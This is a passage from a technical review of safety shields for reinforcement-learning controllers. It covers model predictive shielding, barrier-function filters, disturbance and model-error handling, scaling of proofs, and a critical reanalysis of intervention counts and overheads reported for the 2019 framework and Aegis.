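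Suppose the one-variable plant has the backup policy a = −2s, and the proven set is only the interval from −1 to 1. At s = 1.5, the network proposes a = 0, which would move the state to 1.65. The backup policy would then bring the state through 1.485, 1.337, 1.203 and 1.083 to 0.974, which is in the proven set, so the shield allows the action. If the shield checked only whether 1.65 was in the proven set, as the 2019 rule would with this small an invariant, it would block the action.

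The safety proof is again an induction, but this time it shows that at every step the backup policy could still bring the system safely into the proven set. The shield applies the network's action only after checking that this holds for the next state. If it applies the backup action instead, the system moves one step along a path that was already safe.

Bastani's backup policy has two parts. Near a resting point, such as a cart standing still with its pole upright, an LQR controller keeps the system in place, and a sum-of-squares solver finds the proven set around that point. A second policy tries to bring the system to such a point. It can be a neural network because the shield checks each of its runs in simulation before relying on it.

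In Bastani's experiment, a cart had to move to the right without letting its pole lean more than 0.15 radians. A shield without the second policy kept the system safe but hardly moved the cart, because the system could never leave the small proven set. The full shield also kept the system safe and moved the cart much further. Bastani had trained the network on runs of 200 steps. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded network visited were safe, but the full shield still had no violations.

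Bastani argues that proving safety in advance scales badly, because the proof must cover every state, and that it cannot easily handle unforeseen obstacles. The second objection is stronger. The 2019 framework did find proofs for systems with 16 and 18 state variables, but its invariant depends on the unsafe states the user supplies, so a new obstacle requires a new proof. Model predictive shielding only has to check one simulated run against the obstacles the sensors detect, but it may simulate a hundred steps for every action instead of one. Bastani notes that the shield can safely stop the simulation if time runs out, as long as it then applies the backup action.

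*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a Simplex design that uses runtime checks instead of proving the baseline controller safe in advance, so the baseline can be a neural network too. In one case study, such a design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

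Later work changes the backup policy. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random disturbances, with a guarantee that holds with high probability. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and Rahmani (2024) point out that a fixed backup policy ignores the task and often undoes progress. For example, a robot that brakes whenever its network makes a mistake may never reach its goal. They use a planner to look for a safe recovery that also makes progress, with the network estimating rewards beyond the planner's short horizon.

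### Filters that change the action as little as possible

All the rules so far choose between two complete actions. A safety filter instead chooses from all the actions that meet a safety condition and applies the one closest to the network's proposal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as projecting the network's action onto the set of allowed actions.

The condition usually comes from a control barrier function. This is a function h that is zero or positive on the set of states where the system should stay, the opposite sign from the barrier certificates of the 2019 framework. In discrete time, the condition is

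h(next s) ≥ ρ h(s)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, h can lose at most half its value in one step, so it never becomes negative and the system slows down as it nears the boundary.

For the one-variable plant, let h(s) = 4 − s². At s = 1.5, h is 1.75, so with ρ = 0.5 the next state must have an h of at least 0.875 and can therefore be at most 1.768. If the network proposes 5, the filter changes the action to 1.18, the largest one that meets this condition. The table gives the action that the plant receives and the next state under each rule at s = 1.5.

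| Rule | Network proposes 5 | Network proposes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule, invariant −2 to 2 | −3, next s = 1.35 | 0, next s = 1.65 |
| 2019 rule, invariant −1.5 to 1.5 | −3, next s = 1.35 | −3, next s = 1.35 |
| Aegis, threshold 2 | −3, next s = 1.35 | −3, next s = 1.35 |
| Model predictive shielding, proven set −1 to 1 | −3, next s = 1.35 | 0, next s = 1.65 |
| Barrier-function filter, ρ = 0.5 | 1.18, next s = 1.77 | 0, next s = 1.65 |

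The filter follows the network more closely but leaves the state nearer the limit. With ρ = 0, it would move the state to exactly 2, where the slightest model error is unsafe.

A filter also needs its own proof that every state with h ≥ 0 has an allowed action. Suppose the motor can push only between −1 and 1. At s = 1.95, the strongest push moves the state to 2.045, so no action meets the condition. The function 4 − s² is therefore not a valid control barrier function for that motor.

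A filter could use the barrier certificates from the 2019 framework. If E is a program's barrier certificate, then h = −E never falls while the program acts, so the program's own action always meets the filter's condition and at least one allowed action always exists. However, the filter would have to search for the nearest allowed action at every step, which is harder than evaluating a short formula when E is a polynomial of degree 4.

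Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, try to avoid the filter's runtime overhead by applying it only during training. They also add a reward term that favours actions the filter does not need to correct. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter. Their theorem covers a simplified model with a controller that meets the safety condition, so the evidence that the network is safe on its own comes from experiments.

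Penalising the network for unsafe actions during training probably matters a great deal. Phan and colleagues trained pendulum controllers in two ways and tested each from 1,000 random starting states. When training replaced each unsafe action with the baseline controller's action and learned from the replacement, the finished network proposed an unsafe action in every test run. When training penalised the network for the unsafe action instead, the finished network proposed none. A network trained behind a shield may depend on it, so smooth training is not a good reason to remove the shield.

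### Learned rules for when to trust a controller

Some protection rules have no safety proof. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a method for learned controllers in computer networks. One such controller, Sage, decides how fast a computer sends data. In one scenario, on a fast link that occasionally lost data, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a standard hand-designed method.

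REGUARD first searches for network conditions in which the learned controller, Sage, does much worse than the best of several standard methods. It then compares the two step by step to find the states in which Sage acts too aggressively or too cautiously. From these states it learns short rules that compare measurements, such as delay or data loss, with fixed limits. If a rule matches the current state, the protected controller moves Sage's action by a small fixed amount in the direction the rule gives. Otherwise it leaves the action unchanged. REGUARD then searches for new failures of the protected controller and relearns all the rules from the combined examples, much like a counterexample loop but without a verifier.

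The rules closed 80% of the performance gap for Sage in the first round, and 85% and 79% for controllers of video streaming and load balancing. Hè and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the worst gap found by their search can be from the true worst gap. The theorem does not show that the protected controller avoids any particular state. Proving that would require a model of the network, which REGUARD is designed to do without.

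## Disturbances, model error and system size

The proofs of the 2019 framework hold for a simplified model of the plant. The model uses Euler's method and polynomial approximations, and it assumes known bounds on any disturbance and exact measurements of the state.

### Time steps, polynomials and sensors

Euler's method can err in either direction. Suppose the rule for the one-variable plant is itself an Euler approximation, with a step of 0.1, of a plant whose state changes at the rate s + a. If the controller holds the action constant during the step, the exact rule is

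next s = 1.1052s + 0.1052a

At s = 1.5 the network proposes a = 3.4. The model predicts a next state of 1.99, so a shield with the invariant −2 ≤ s ≤ 2 allows the action, but the real next state is 2.015. With the 0.01-second step of the 2019 experiments, the error per step would be about a hundred times smaller.

For a plant that oscillates, the error usually goes the other way. A frictionless weight on a spring has constant energy, but in the Euler model its energy grows at every step. At one radian per second with a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, or about 65% over 5,000 steps. This error makes a proof harder to find, but it does not make an unsafe system look safe.

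Zhu and colleagues mention Runge–Kutta methods as a more precise alternative to Euler's method, but these complicate the proof. For the Duffing oscillator, one Euler step is a polynomial of degree 3, while one step of the standard four-stage Runge–Kutta method is a polynomial of degree 9. With a certificate of degree 4, the condition that the certificate never increases would then have degree 36 instead of 12.

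The polynomial approximations add their own error. Gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle η, and a cubic Taylor expansion replaces the sine with η − η³/6, with η in radians. This gives 0.3906 instead of 0.3907 at 23 degrees, and 0.925 instead of 1 at 90 degrees. The approximate pull is always weaker than the real one, so the model pendulum is easier to balance than the real pendulum. It is safer to bound the sine, which for positive angles in this range lies between η − η³/6 and η − η³/6 + η⁵/120. A proof that holds for every pull between these bounds also covers the real pendulum. The linear bounds that Anderson and colleagues wrote by hand for REVEL serve the same purpose.

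Sensor errors affect both the program's action and the shield's runtime check. If the sensor on the one-variable plant can be off by 0.05, the action chosen by the program a = −2s can shift the next state by up to 0.01. The runtime check multiplies the measured state by 1.1, so its prediction can be off by 0.055. To stay safe, the shield would have to keep the predicted state at least 0.055 inside the invariant.

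### Disturbances in the proof

Zhu and colleagues model a disturbance d by adding it to the plant's rate of change, which becomes f(s, a) + d. In their lane-keeping benchmark, d represents the curvature of the road. The certificate conditions must hold for every value of d within its bounds.

For the one-variable plant, let w be the shift that the disturbance adds in one step, and suppose it is at most 0.2 in either direction. Under the program a = −2s, the closed loop is

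next s = 0.9s + w

The interval from −2 to 2 is still an invariant, because 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2. The interval from −1 to 1 is no longer invariant, since the state can move from 1 to 1.1. This program can withstand a disturbance of at most 0.2. With a steady disturbance of 0.21, a run from s = 1 passes 2 at step 23.

The certificate E(s) = s² − 4 describes this invariant but fails the never-increasing condition, because a shift of 0.2 from s = 0 raises its value from −4 to −3.96. No other polynomial works either. The disturbance can move the state from 0 to any point within 0.2 and then straight back to 0. E may not increase in either step, so it must have the same value at all of these points. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, and a constant cannot be both positive on the unsafe states and at most zero on the initial ones.

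The same argument applies to any plant with a resting point around which the disturbance can push every variable independently. Zhu and colleagues write that their condition supports disturbances, and their tool found a single provable formula for lane keeping. The argument does not directly contradict the lane-keeping result, because the disturbance there is road curvature, a single number that cannot push all four state variables independently.

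An invariant needs less than the never-increasing condition. It is enough that E(next s) ≤ 0 whenever E(s) ≤ 0, for every allowed disturbance. This is awkward for a solver, because the unknown E determines where the condition applies. The following condition is slightly stricter and much easier to search with:

E(next s) ≤ 0.9 E(s) for every state and every allowed disturbance

If E(s) is at most zero, so is 0.9 E(s), and the state stays in the invariant. Like the exponential condition for continuous time, this one lets E rise inside the invariant and keeps the search convex. A factor of 1 in place of 0.9 would give back the original condition. For E(s) = s² − 4 the proof takes one line:

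0.9E(s) − E(next s) = (0.3s − 3w)² + 10(0.04 − w²)

The first term is a square, and the second is never negative when w is between −0.2 and 0.2.

The bounds on the disturbance are also an assumption. Zhu and colleagues assume that a system can estimate tight bounds at runtime by fitting a normal distribution. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so any bound taken from it holds only with some probability. A normally distributed disturbance exceeds a bound of three standard deviations in about 0.27% of steps, or 13 to 14 times in 5,000 steps. Exceeding the bound once does harm only if the state is near the edge of the invariant. A more basic difficulty is that the proof is done before the system runs, so it no longer applies if the bounds estimated at runtime turn out wider than those it used.

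### Disturbances at runtime

The 2019 override rule predicts one next state, but a disturbed plant has many possible next states. For example, in the one-variable plant with the invariant from −2 to 2 and a disturbance of up to 0.2, the network proposes a = 3.4 at s = 1.5. The shield predicts 1.99 and allows the action, but the disturbance can take the state to 2.19, outside the invariant. The proof for the program does not rule this out, because it covers disturbances only while the program is acting.

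REVEL uses a stricter rule. For each state and action, its worst-case model gives a set that must contain every next state the real plant could reach. The shield allows the network's action only if the whole set lies in the invariant. At s = 1.5, an action a can lead anywhere from 1.45 + 0.1a to 1.85 + 0.1a, so this rule allows actions from −34.5 to 1.5, whereas the single prediction allowed actions from −36.5 to 3.5. At s = 2, the strict rule allows no action above −4, which is the action the program itself takes.

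The stricter rule makes the shield somewhat less permissive, and a wider worst-case model makes it even less so. Anderson and colleagues fix the model before training starts, which they name as a limitation. Updating the model as data accumulate could narrow its bounds.

Xiong and Jagannathan also check all possible next states, but they compare the network's action with the program's. They verify the program against more noise than they expect in the real system. At runtime, the shield allows the network's action if every state it could lead to under the real noise is one the program could have reached under the verified noise. If the verified noise on the one-variable plant is 0.2 and the real noise is 0.05, the network may move the plant up to 0.15 away from where the program would have moved it, so the two actions may differ by up to 1.5.

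This is a threshold rule like the one in Aegis, except that the threshold follows from a proof. On the one-variable plant, a difference of λ between the two actions shifts the next state by 0.1λ, as a disturbance would. This shift and the disturbance together must stay within a margin of 0.2, so the largest safe threshold is 2 without a disturbance, 1 with a disturbance of 0.1, and 0 with a disturbance of 0.2. Aegis's model has no disturbance term, so its design reserves no margin for one.

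Xiong and Jagannathan's rule also allows any action that is certain to lead to an initial state. This is sound if the plant's equations stay the same and the program restarts its schedule of controllers at that moment, but their algorithm does not include a restart. For a drone in changing wind, even a restart would not be enough, because the proof assumed the wind conditions at the beginning of the run.

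### Inferring a plant model

Sometimes nobody has the plant's equations. Zhu and colleagues suggest inferring them from experiments with existing algorithms, and Aegis has an inference step built in. It looks for a linear model

f(s, a) ≈ As + Ba

where A and B are matrices of constants. To find one column of A, it raises one state variable by a tiny amount ε, lowers it by the same amount, and divides the difference between the two rates of change by 2ε. It treats each remaining state variable and each action in the same way.

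The experiments used ε = 1.49 × 10⁻¹⁰. No physical sensor could resolve so small a change, so in practice the method needs a simulator of the plant, even though it does not need the equations.

A linear model is most accurate around an equilibrium, a state and action at which nothing changes. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues instead linearized around a randomly chosen initial state, because a user may not know the equilibrium. For the pendulum, this can make the model underestimate gravity's pull. At 0 degrees the sine has slope 1, so the model's pull is η, which overestimates the real pull at every other angle and is therefore conservative. At 20 degrees the slope is 0.94. Because the model has no constant term, its pull becomes 0.94η, which underestimates the real pull at all angles up to about 35 degrees, including the whole 30-degree range that the shield has to protect.

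Shi and colleagues measured model error by running each of their eight systems for 5,000 steps under both the original and inferred dynamics. The mean squared difference between the states averaged 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ over the eight systems, and 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when they inferred the models at equilibrium points. They call these figures mean squared errors in the text and mean absolute errors in the table. The text gives the largest error as 9.9 × 10⁻⁸, but the table lists 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the quadcopter.

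If these are squared errors, they limit how far the models diverged in the tests. A mean of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ over 5,000 steps gives a total squared error of 0.0007, so no single error in that run can exceed about 0.026, or 1.5 degrees for an angle. The inferred models tracked these runs well.

A proof depends on the largest model error anywhere in the region it covers, under any action the network might propose. A long test run gives little information about that error. The networks brought these systems to rest in about 13 steps on average, so nearly all of the 5,000 comparisons probably describe a plant that is hardly moving. A shield matters most near the limits, where the sine and its straight-line approximation differ most. The equilibrium results have a similar weakness. Three of the eight errors are exactly zero, which is hard to explain for a nonlinear plant in motion. Either those runs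 started at rest and stayed there, or the simulated plants were linear.

Xiong and Jagannathan suggest that a linear model can be used soundly by counting its approximation error as part of the noise. For pendulum angles within 30 degrees, the angle η differs from its sine by at most 0.024, so a proof that allows for a disturbance of that size in the pull of gravity would also cover the nonlinear pendulum. Aegis does not do this. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a linear model can describe the plant well enough, and that this may fail for other systems.

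### Proofs for larger plants

The 2019 paper's benchmarks have between 2 and 18 state variables. The computation needed to search for polynomial certificates grows quickly with this number, because the matrix in a sum-of-squares test has one row for every product of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree. The table gives the number of rows for a linear plant with a linear program.

| State variables | Certificate of degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
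|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 16 | 17 | 153 | 4,845 |
| 896 | 897 | 402,753 | about 27 billion |

A matrix with 4,845 rows has more than 11 million distinct entries, which helps explain why the degree-8 search for the eight-car platoon timed out. Nonlinear plants need even larger matrices, because substituting the plant's equations into the certificate raises the degree.

Other exact methods could handle even fewer variables. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a safe set for a nonlinear plant by solving a differential equation over the whole state space, and Zhu and colleagues put its practical limit at about five variables.

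Xiong and Jagannathan handle much larger systems by restricting their method to linear plants and not producing certificates. Under a linear controller, one step of a linear plant multiplies the state by a matrix, so many steps multiply it by the product of those matrices. The method uses this product to compute lower and upper bounds on each variable and checks them against the limits. Computation per step grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. Their largest systems are copies of a helicopter model with 28 variables, verified for 1,000 steps.

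| Helicopter copies | State variables | Average time to a full proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 2.1 s |
| 8 | 224 | 70 s |
| 16 | 448 | 458 s |
| 32 | 896 | 2,963 s |
| 64 | 1,792 | none within an hour |

The copies do not interact, so the matrix for 32 helicopters consists of 32 separate blocks, with small random changes to the strength of the actions and to the limits. Verifying the helicopters one at a time would take about 32 × 2.1 = 67 seconds instead of 2,963. Xiong and Jagannathan acknowledge that they could have treated each component separately and say they stacked them to test scaling. The experiment shows that the computation can handle 896 variables, but it is weak evidence that the method would work on a single machine with 896 interacting variables, for which good controllers may be much harder to find.

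The way the method adds up noise raises a more serious doubt. The published formula sums the multipliers that carry each step's noise forward, then applies the noise bound once to the sum. This is correct if the noise is the same at every step. If the noise changes, its effects can add up even where multipliers of opposite sign cancel in the formula. For example, the one-variable plant with the program a = −20s has next state −0.9s + w, where the noise w is at most 0.3 in magnitude. For a run from s = 1, the formula bounds the state's magnitude by 0.71 after seven steps, but noise that alternates between −0.3 and 0.3 can take the state to −2.04, which is unsafe. The formula has the same weakness for plants that oscillate, since small pushes timed to the oscillation build it up and a steady push does not. Random noise rarely follows such a pattern, so the absence of violations in the experiments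 is only weak evidence that the bound holds.

When the noise is too large for a full proof, the method can still bound the probability of safety. For the pendulum, it proved safety with noise of up to 0.015 per step. With noise of 0.0175, the bound dropped to 0.97, and training had 13 violations with the shield and 1,890 without it. The bound applies to the chance that the state is safe at each step, averaged over the steps, not to the chance that a whole run stays safe. Over 500 steps, it allows an average of 15 unsafe steps per run.

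### Learning an invariant from data

Another approach estimates the safe set directly from recorded transitions. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* for plants with random behaviour and unknown equations. They assume that the probabilities of the next state are sums, with unknown weights, of known functions of the state and action, called features. The plant does not have to be linear, but the user has to supply suitable features.

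Since the next state is random, they ask for less than an ordinary invariant. A set qualifies if, from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method finds such a set as follows:

1. Start with all the states that are within the safety limits.
2. For each state, work backward from step N to estimate the highest probability of staying in the set. The estimate comes from a least-squares fit to the data, minus a margin that is larger for states and actions the data rarely include.
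3. Remove the states whose estimate is below 1 − ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more states drop out.

A search that reuses the same data can settle on a set that looks safe only in those data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore treat the result as a candidate and test it once on fresh data. If it passes, the guarantee holds with a confidence η that the user chooses. This confidence accounts for chance in the test data, whereas ε accounts for chance during a run.

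The guarantee weakens over long runs. With ε = 0.01 and N = 100, a run of 5,000 steps has 50 blocks, so the guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The published shielding algorithms use N = 1, for which the same ε guarantees almost nothing over 5,000 steps. With N = 1, guaranteeing 99% for the whole run would require an ε of about 0.000002. A larger N makes the shield harder to use, because an action may be safe only if particular actions follow it. A network that picks freely from the safe actions at every step can therefore lose the N-step guarantee.

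The shield can grow as data accumulate, but it needs an initial safe set with known safe actions, and the method assumes a finite number of actions. Each new set needs its own test. If 20 tests are independent and each has 95% confidence, the chance that all of them are correct could be as low as 36%.

The number of state variables limits this method too. For continuous states, it evaluates the set on a grid and subtracts an allowance for the gaps between grid points. This allowance must be smaller than ε. With ten features that each change by at most 1 per unit of state, and ε = 0.01, the grid spacing has to be below 0.001. Two variables between −1 and 1 then need about 4 million grid points, and four need about 16 trillion.

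## How often shields intervene and what they cost

A provably safe shield is not useful if it overrides the network at every step, because the plant then behaves as if the network were not there. Tests of the 2019 framework and of Aegis therefore also measure how often the shield acts, how much computing time it takes and how quickly the plant settles.

### What the tests measure

Both Zhu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues simulate each system in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, with and without a shield. They report these quantities:

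- Failures: the number of runs in which the network, acting alone, enters an unsafe state.
- Intervention count: the number of time steps, over all the runs, at which the shield replaces the network's action.
- Intervention rate: the intervention count divided by the number of steps, here 5 million.
- Necessary interventions: those that prevent a safety violation.
- Running-time overhead: the extra computing time that the shield needs. If a simulation takes 100 seconds without the shield and 105 seconds with it, the overhead is 5%.
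- Steps to steady state: the average number of steps before the system comes to rest at its target.

The intervention count is the usual measure of permissiveness, but it also depends on the network. Suppose the network for the one-variable plant has learned a = −2s. Neither a shield with the invariant from −1 to 1 nor a shield with the invariant from −2 to 2 would intervene, although the second allows far more actions.

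Whether an intervention counts as necessary depends on what controls the system afterwards. With the invariant from −1 to 1 and a network that does nothing, the shield intervenes at s = 0.95 because the network's action would lead to 1.045. If the shield had allowed that action and the program had then taken over, the state would have gone back to 0.94, so the intervention was unnecessary. If the network had stayed in control, the state would have passed 2 after eight steps, so the intervention was necessary.

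The number of steps to steady state depends on how close to the target the state must be to count as settled. Under the program a = −2s, a run from s = 1 takes 29 steps to get within 0.05 of zero and 44 steps to get within 0.01.

### The fifteen benchmarks of 2019

Seven of the fifteen benchmarks had no failures and no interventions. Five of these are linear plants, including a satellite, an electric motor and a car's suspension. The other two are a model of blood sugar in diabetic patients and a data centre with three server racks that heat one another. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of these systems. The networks never needed a shield in the tests, so the results show that the shields caused no trouble but provide little evidence of how permissive they are.

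The table gives the other eight benchmarks. The column of interventions per failure divides one count by the other.

| Benchmark | State variables | Failures in 1,000 runs | Interventions | Interventions per failure | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 1.0 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum (23-degree limit) | 2 | 60 | 65 | 1.1 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 38 | 5.6% |
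| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 3.9 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 1.8 | 8.7% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3.2% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 27 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 253 | 21.3% |

The shields prevented every failure, and those for the quadcopter, the pendulum and the platoon of four cars intervened only about once per failure prevented. A run in which the shield never acts is identical to an unshielded run, so preventing a failure takes at least one intervention. If the shielded and unshielded tests started from the same states, at least 182 of the quadcopter's 185 interventions and 60 of the pendulum's 65 were therefore necessary.

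### Most steps come after the system has settled

Zhu and colleagues call the number of interventions remarkably low as a percentage of all simulation steps. For the pendulum, 65 interventions in 5 million steps is a rate of 0.0013%. But the pendulum settles after an average of 44.2 steps and stands almost still for the rest of each 5,000-step run. The network has little opportunity to do anything dangerous during that time, so including those steps lowers the intervention rate for any shield. Runs of 50,000 steps would give a rate ten times lower for the same shield and network.

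A more informative rate counts only the steps before the system settles. The table gives a rough estimate of this rate, calculated as the number of interventions divided by 1,000 times the average number of steps to steady state. This assumes every intervention happens before the system settles.

| Benchmark | Average steps to steady state | Rate over all steps | Rough rate before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
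| Quadcopter | 7.2 | 0.0037% | 2.6% |
| Pendulum | 44.2 | 0.0013% | 0.15% |
| Cart-pole | 681.3 | 0.036% | 0.26% |
| Self-driving | 145.9 | 0.0047% | 0.16% |
| Lane keeping | 375.3 | 0.0013% | 0.017% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 7.6 | 0.00016% | 0.11% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 38.5 | 0.022% | 2.8% |
| Oscillator | 693.5 | 1.9% | 13.5% |

The new rates are 7 to 700 times higher, and they change the order of the benchmarks. The quadcopter's shield intervenes less often than the cart-pole's over all steps, but about ten times as often before the systems settle, because the quadcopter comes to rest in about seven steps.

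The assumption is weakest for the oscillator and lane keeping. Zhu and colleagues observed that the oscillator's network often moved the system back and forth across the safety limit, so some interventions may come late in a run. On the lane-keeping benchmark, a bend in the road can push a settled car off its line at any time. In both cases, late interventions would make the true rate before settling lower than the table's.

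The average over 1,000 runs also doesn't show how the interventions are distributed. The platoon of eight cars had 1,080 interventions with the shield and 40 failures without it. If all the interventions happened in the 40 runs that would have failed, those runs had 27 each on average and the other 960 had none. A typical run of this platoon settles in 38.5 steps, so the program would have been in control for much of that time in those 40 runs.

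### Why interventions outnumber failures

The shield may have to correct the network many times to prevent a single failure in a run. This happened with the platoon of eight cars, where the network followed one unsafe action with another. Zhu and colleagues report that all the interventions on this benchmark took place in states that were truly unsafe for the network. The ratio of 27 interventions to one failure was therefore high because the network could not recover by itself, and a more permissive shield would not have helped much.

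On the oscillator, about 24,000 interventions (26%) did not prevent an unsafe decision, more than the other seven benchmarks' combined total of about 3,400. Excluding those 24,000, the shield still intervened about 69,000 times, or 187 times per failure, so the network remains the main cause of the interventions.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that unsafe networks, rather than poor programs, cause most interventions. Their figures support this for the platoon and the oscillator, but they give no such analysis for the cart-pole, whose shield intervened 38 times per failure. The shield's proof needed four invariants, so the region it allows may be awkwardly shaped and exclude many safe states. The network may equally have the same trouble as the platoon's, and the published counts fit both explanations.

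### Higher-degree certificates

A certificate of higher degree can describe a larger invariant, which should mean fewer interventions, but it also has more terms for the shield to evaluate at every step. Zhu and colleagues compared degrees 2, 4 and 8 on three benchmarks. The table leaves out the cases in which the solver found no proof within two hours.

| Benchmark | Degree | Interventions | Overhead |
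|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 40,542 | 7.8% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 128,851 | 7.0% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 123,671 | 26.9% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 2 | 43,952 | 8.4% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 4 | 37,990 | 9.2% |

The higher degree was worthwhile for the pendulum, where it removed 24% of the interventions and added one percentage point of overhead. For self-driving, it removed only 4% and almost quadrupled the overhead. For the platoon, going from degree 2 to degree 4 removed 14% and added little running time, although the proof took three times as long.

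A higher-degree template doesn't guarantee fewer interventions. The degree-8 template includes every degree-4 polynomial, so the largest invariant it can express is at least as large. But the solver returns any valid certificate, not necessarily the one with the largest invariant, so part of the difference between the rows may be due to chance.

The jump in overhead for self-driving is also hard to explain by arithmetic alone. Going from degree 4 to degree 8 adds 425 terms for a plant with four variables, while the network in the main experiment has about 61,000 weights, each of which needs a multiplication at every step. The platoon's certificate grew by nearly 4,700 terms and its overhead rose by less than one percentage point, though its network is several times larger. Zhu and colleagues say only that high-degree polynomials take time to compute. The overhead may depend as much on how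 the code evaluated the polynomials as on their degree. If so, a better implementation would make degree 8 more attractive.

The counts in this table are far higher than those in the main results. At degree 4, which the main experiment also used, the table lists 40,542 interventions for the pendulum, compared with 65 in the main results. The counts are 128,851 and 236 for self-driving, and 37,990 and 1,080 for the platoon. The conference version (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) has the same numbers as the preprint, and neither version explains the difference.

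The two experiments cannot have tested the same networks under the same conditions. If the systems had settled as fast as in the main experiment, and all interventions had come before settling, the shields would have acted in 92% of the steps before settling for the pendulum, 88% for self-driving and 99% for the platoon, leaving the networks in control of hardly anything. Zhu and colleagues may have used other networks or tighter limits here. The same paper's experiments with changed plants also produced counts in the thousands for the pendulum. The comparison between degrees is still informative, but 65 interventions can't be taken as typical of a pendulum shield until it is known why another test of the same plant gave 40,542.

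### Computing time

The overhead in the main experiment ranged from 2.0% for the electric motor to 21.3% for the oscillator. Most of it comes from the shield's check, which predicts the next state and evaluates the certificate at every step. The suspension benchmark had an overhead of 8.7% even though the shield never intervened.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the oscillator's high overhead to its many interventions. That seems unlikely, because the shield intervenes in only 1.9% of steps. If the check alone added 9.7%, the highest overhead on any other benchmark, the interventions would have to add the remaining 11.7 percentage points. Each one would then have to take about six times as long as an unshielded step, even though the shield only evaluates a linear formula with 19 coefficients when it intervenes.

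The size of the certificate is a more likely cause. The oscillator's certificate is a polynomial of degree 4 in 18 variables, which has 7,315 terms, and its network has about 52,000 weights. The certificate for the platoon of eight cars has 4,845 terms, but its network has roughly 330,000 weights, so the check adds a smaller percentage to a longer computation. The percentage overhead can therefore be low because the network is slow.

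Whether an overhead matters depends on the time available. The simulated controllers act every 10 milliseconds. If a network takes 1 millisecond to compute an action, an overhead of 21% adds about 0.2 milliseconds, and the controller still finishes well within the 10 milliseconds available. On a small processor that needs 9 milliseconds to run the network, the same percentage would make the controller miss its deadline.

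Building a shield also takes time, but only once. In the 2019 experiments, it took from 41 seconds to about 20 minutes, and training each network took 15 to 20 minutes. Only the shields for the pendulum, the cart-pole and the platoon of eight cars took longer to build than their networks took to train. A system with more variables doesn't always take longer to shield. The pendulum has two variables and needed 1,107 seconds, while the oscillator has 18 and needed 618. The pendulum's shield has three branches, and each new branch requires further imitation searches and proofs. Aegis needed 112 seconds on average, which Shi and colleagues found to be three times faster than the 2019 framework on their systems.

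### Aegis against the 2019 framework

Shi and colleagues designed Aegis to intervene less often and run faster than shields that use a polynomial check, which Aegis replaces with a threshold. They built both kinds of shield for the same networks, repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

The first version of their paper tested four systems. The table gives its figures for each.

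| System | Interventions, 2019 framework | Interventions, Aegis | Overhead, 2019 framework | Overhead, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 296 | 232 | 12.1% | 5.3% |
| Pendulum | 50 | 45 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| Cart-pole | 1,941 | 1,133 | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Self-driving | 147 | 127 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Average | 609 | 384 | 10.5% | 5.0% |

Aegis intervened less often than the 2019 shields on every system, and the differences were statistically significant at the 99% level. But the cart-pole accounts for 90% of the total reduction. On the other three systems together, the 2019 shields intervened 493 times and Aegis 404 times, a ratio of 1.2, compared with 1.6 on average across all the systems.

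The revised version extends the comparison to eight systems, including a platoon of four cars and second versions of the pendulum, cart-pole and self-driving car. Aegis averaged 313 interventions and the 2019 framework 473. (One summary in the revised paper still gives 384, the average from the earlier version.) Aegis's time overhead was 2.2 times lower and its memory overhead 3.9 times lower. The share of its interventions that were necessary was 10.2% higher on average.

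Some of this advantage comes from the design. For a plant with two variables, a certificate of degree 4 has 15 terms and the linear program has two. With 18 variables, they would have 7,315 and 18 terms, so Aegis should gain more on larger plants, though the largest plant tested has seven state variables. Memory use falls from about 3.3 to 0.85 megabytes, which is a small saving for most computers but could matter on a drone's embedded processor.

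The 2019 framework's results also seem to depend on who runs it. In both papers the quadcopter's network failed in 182 of 1,000 runs, but the 2019 shield intervened 185 times in the original experiment and 296 times when Shi and colleagues rebuilt it. That gap is larger than the one between their rebuilt shield and Aegis. The imitation search is random, so two attempts can produce different programs and invariants, and the two teams may also have used different networks. Averaging over ten repetitions protects comparisons within one paper from such differences, but it does not make counts comparable between papers.

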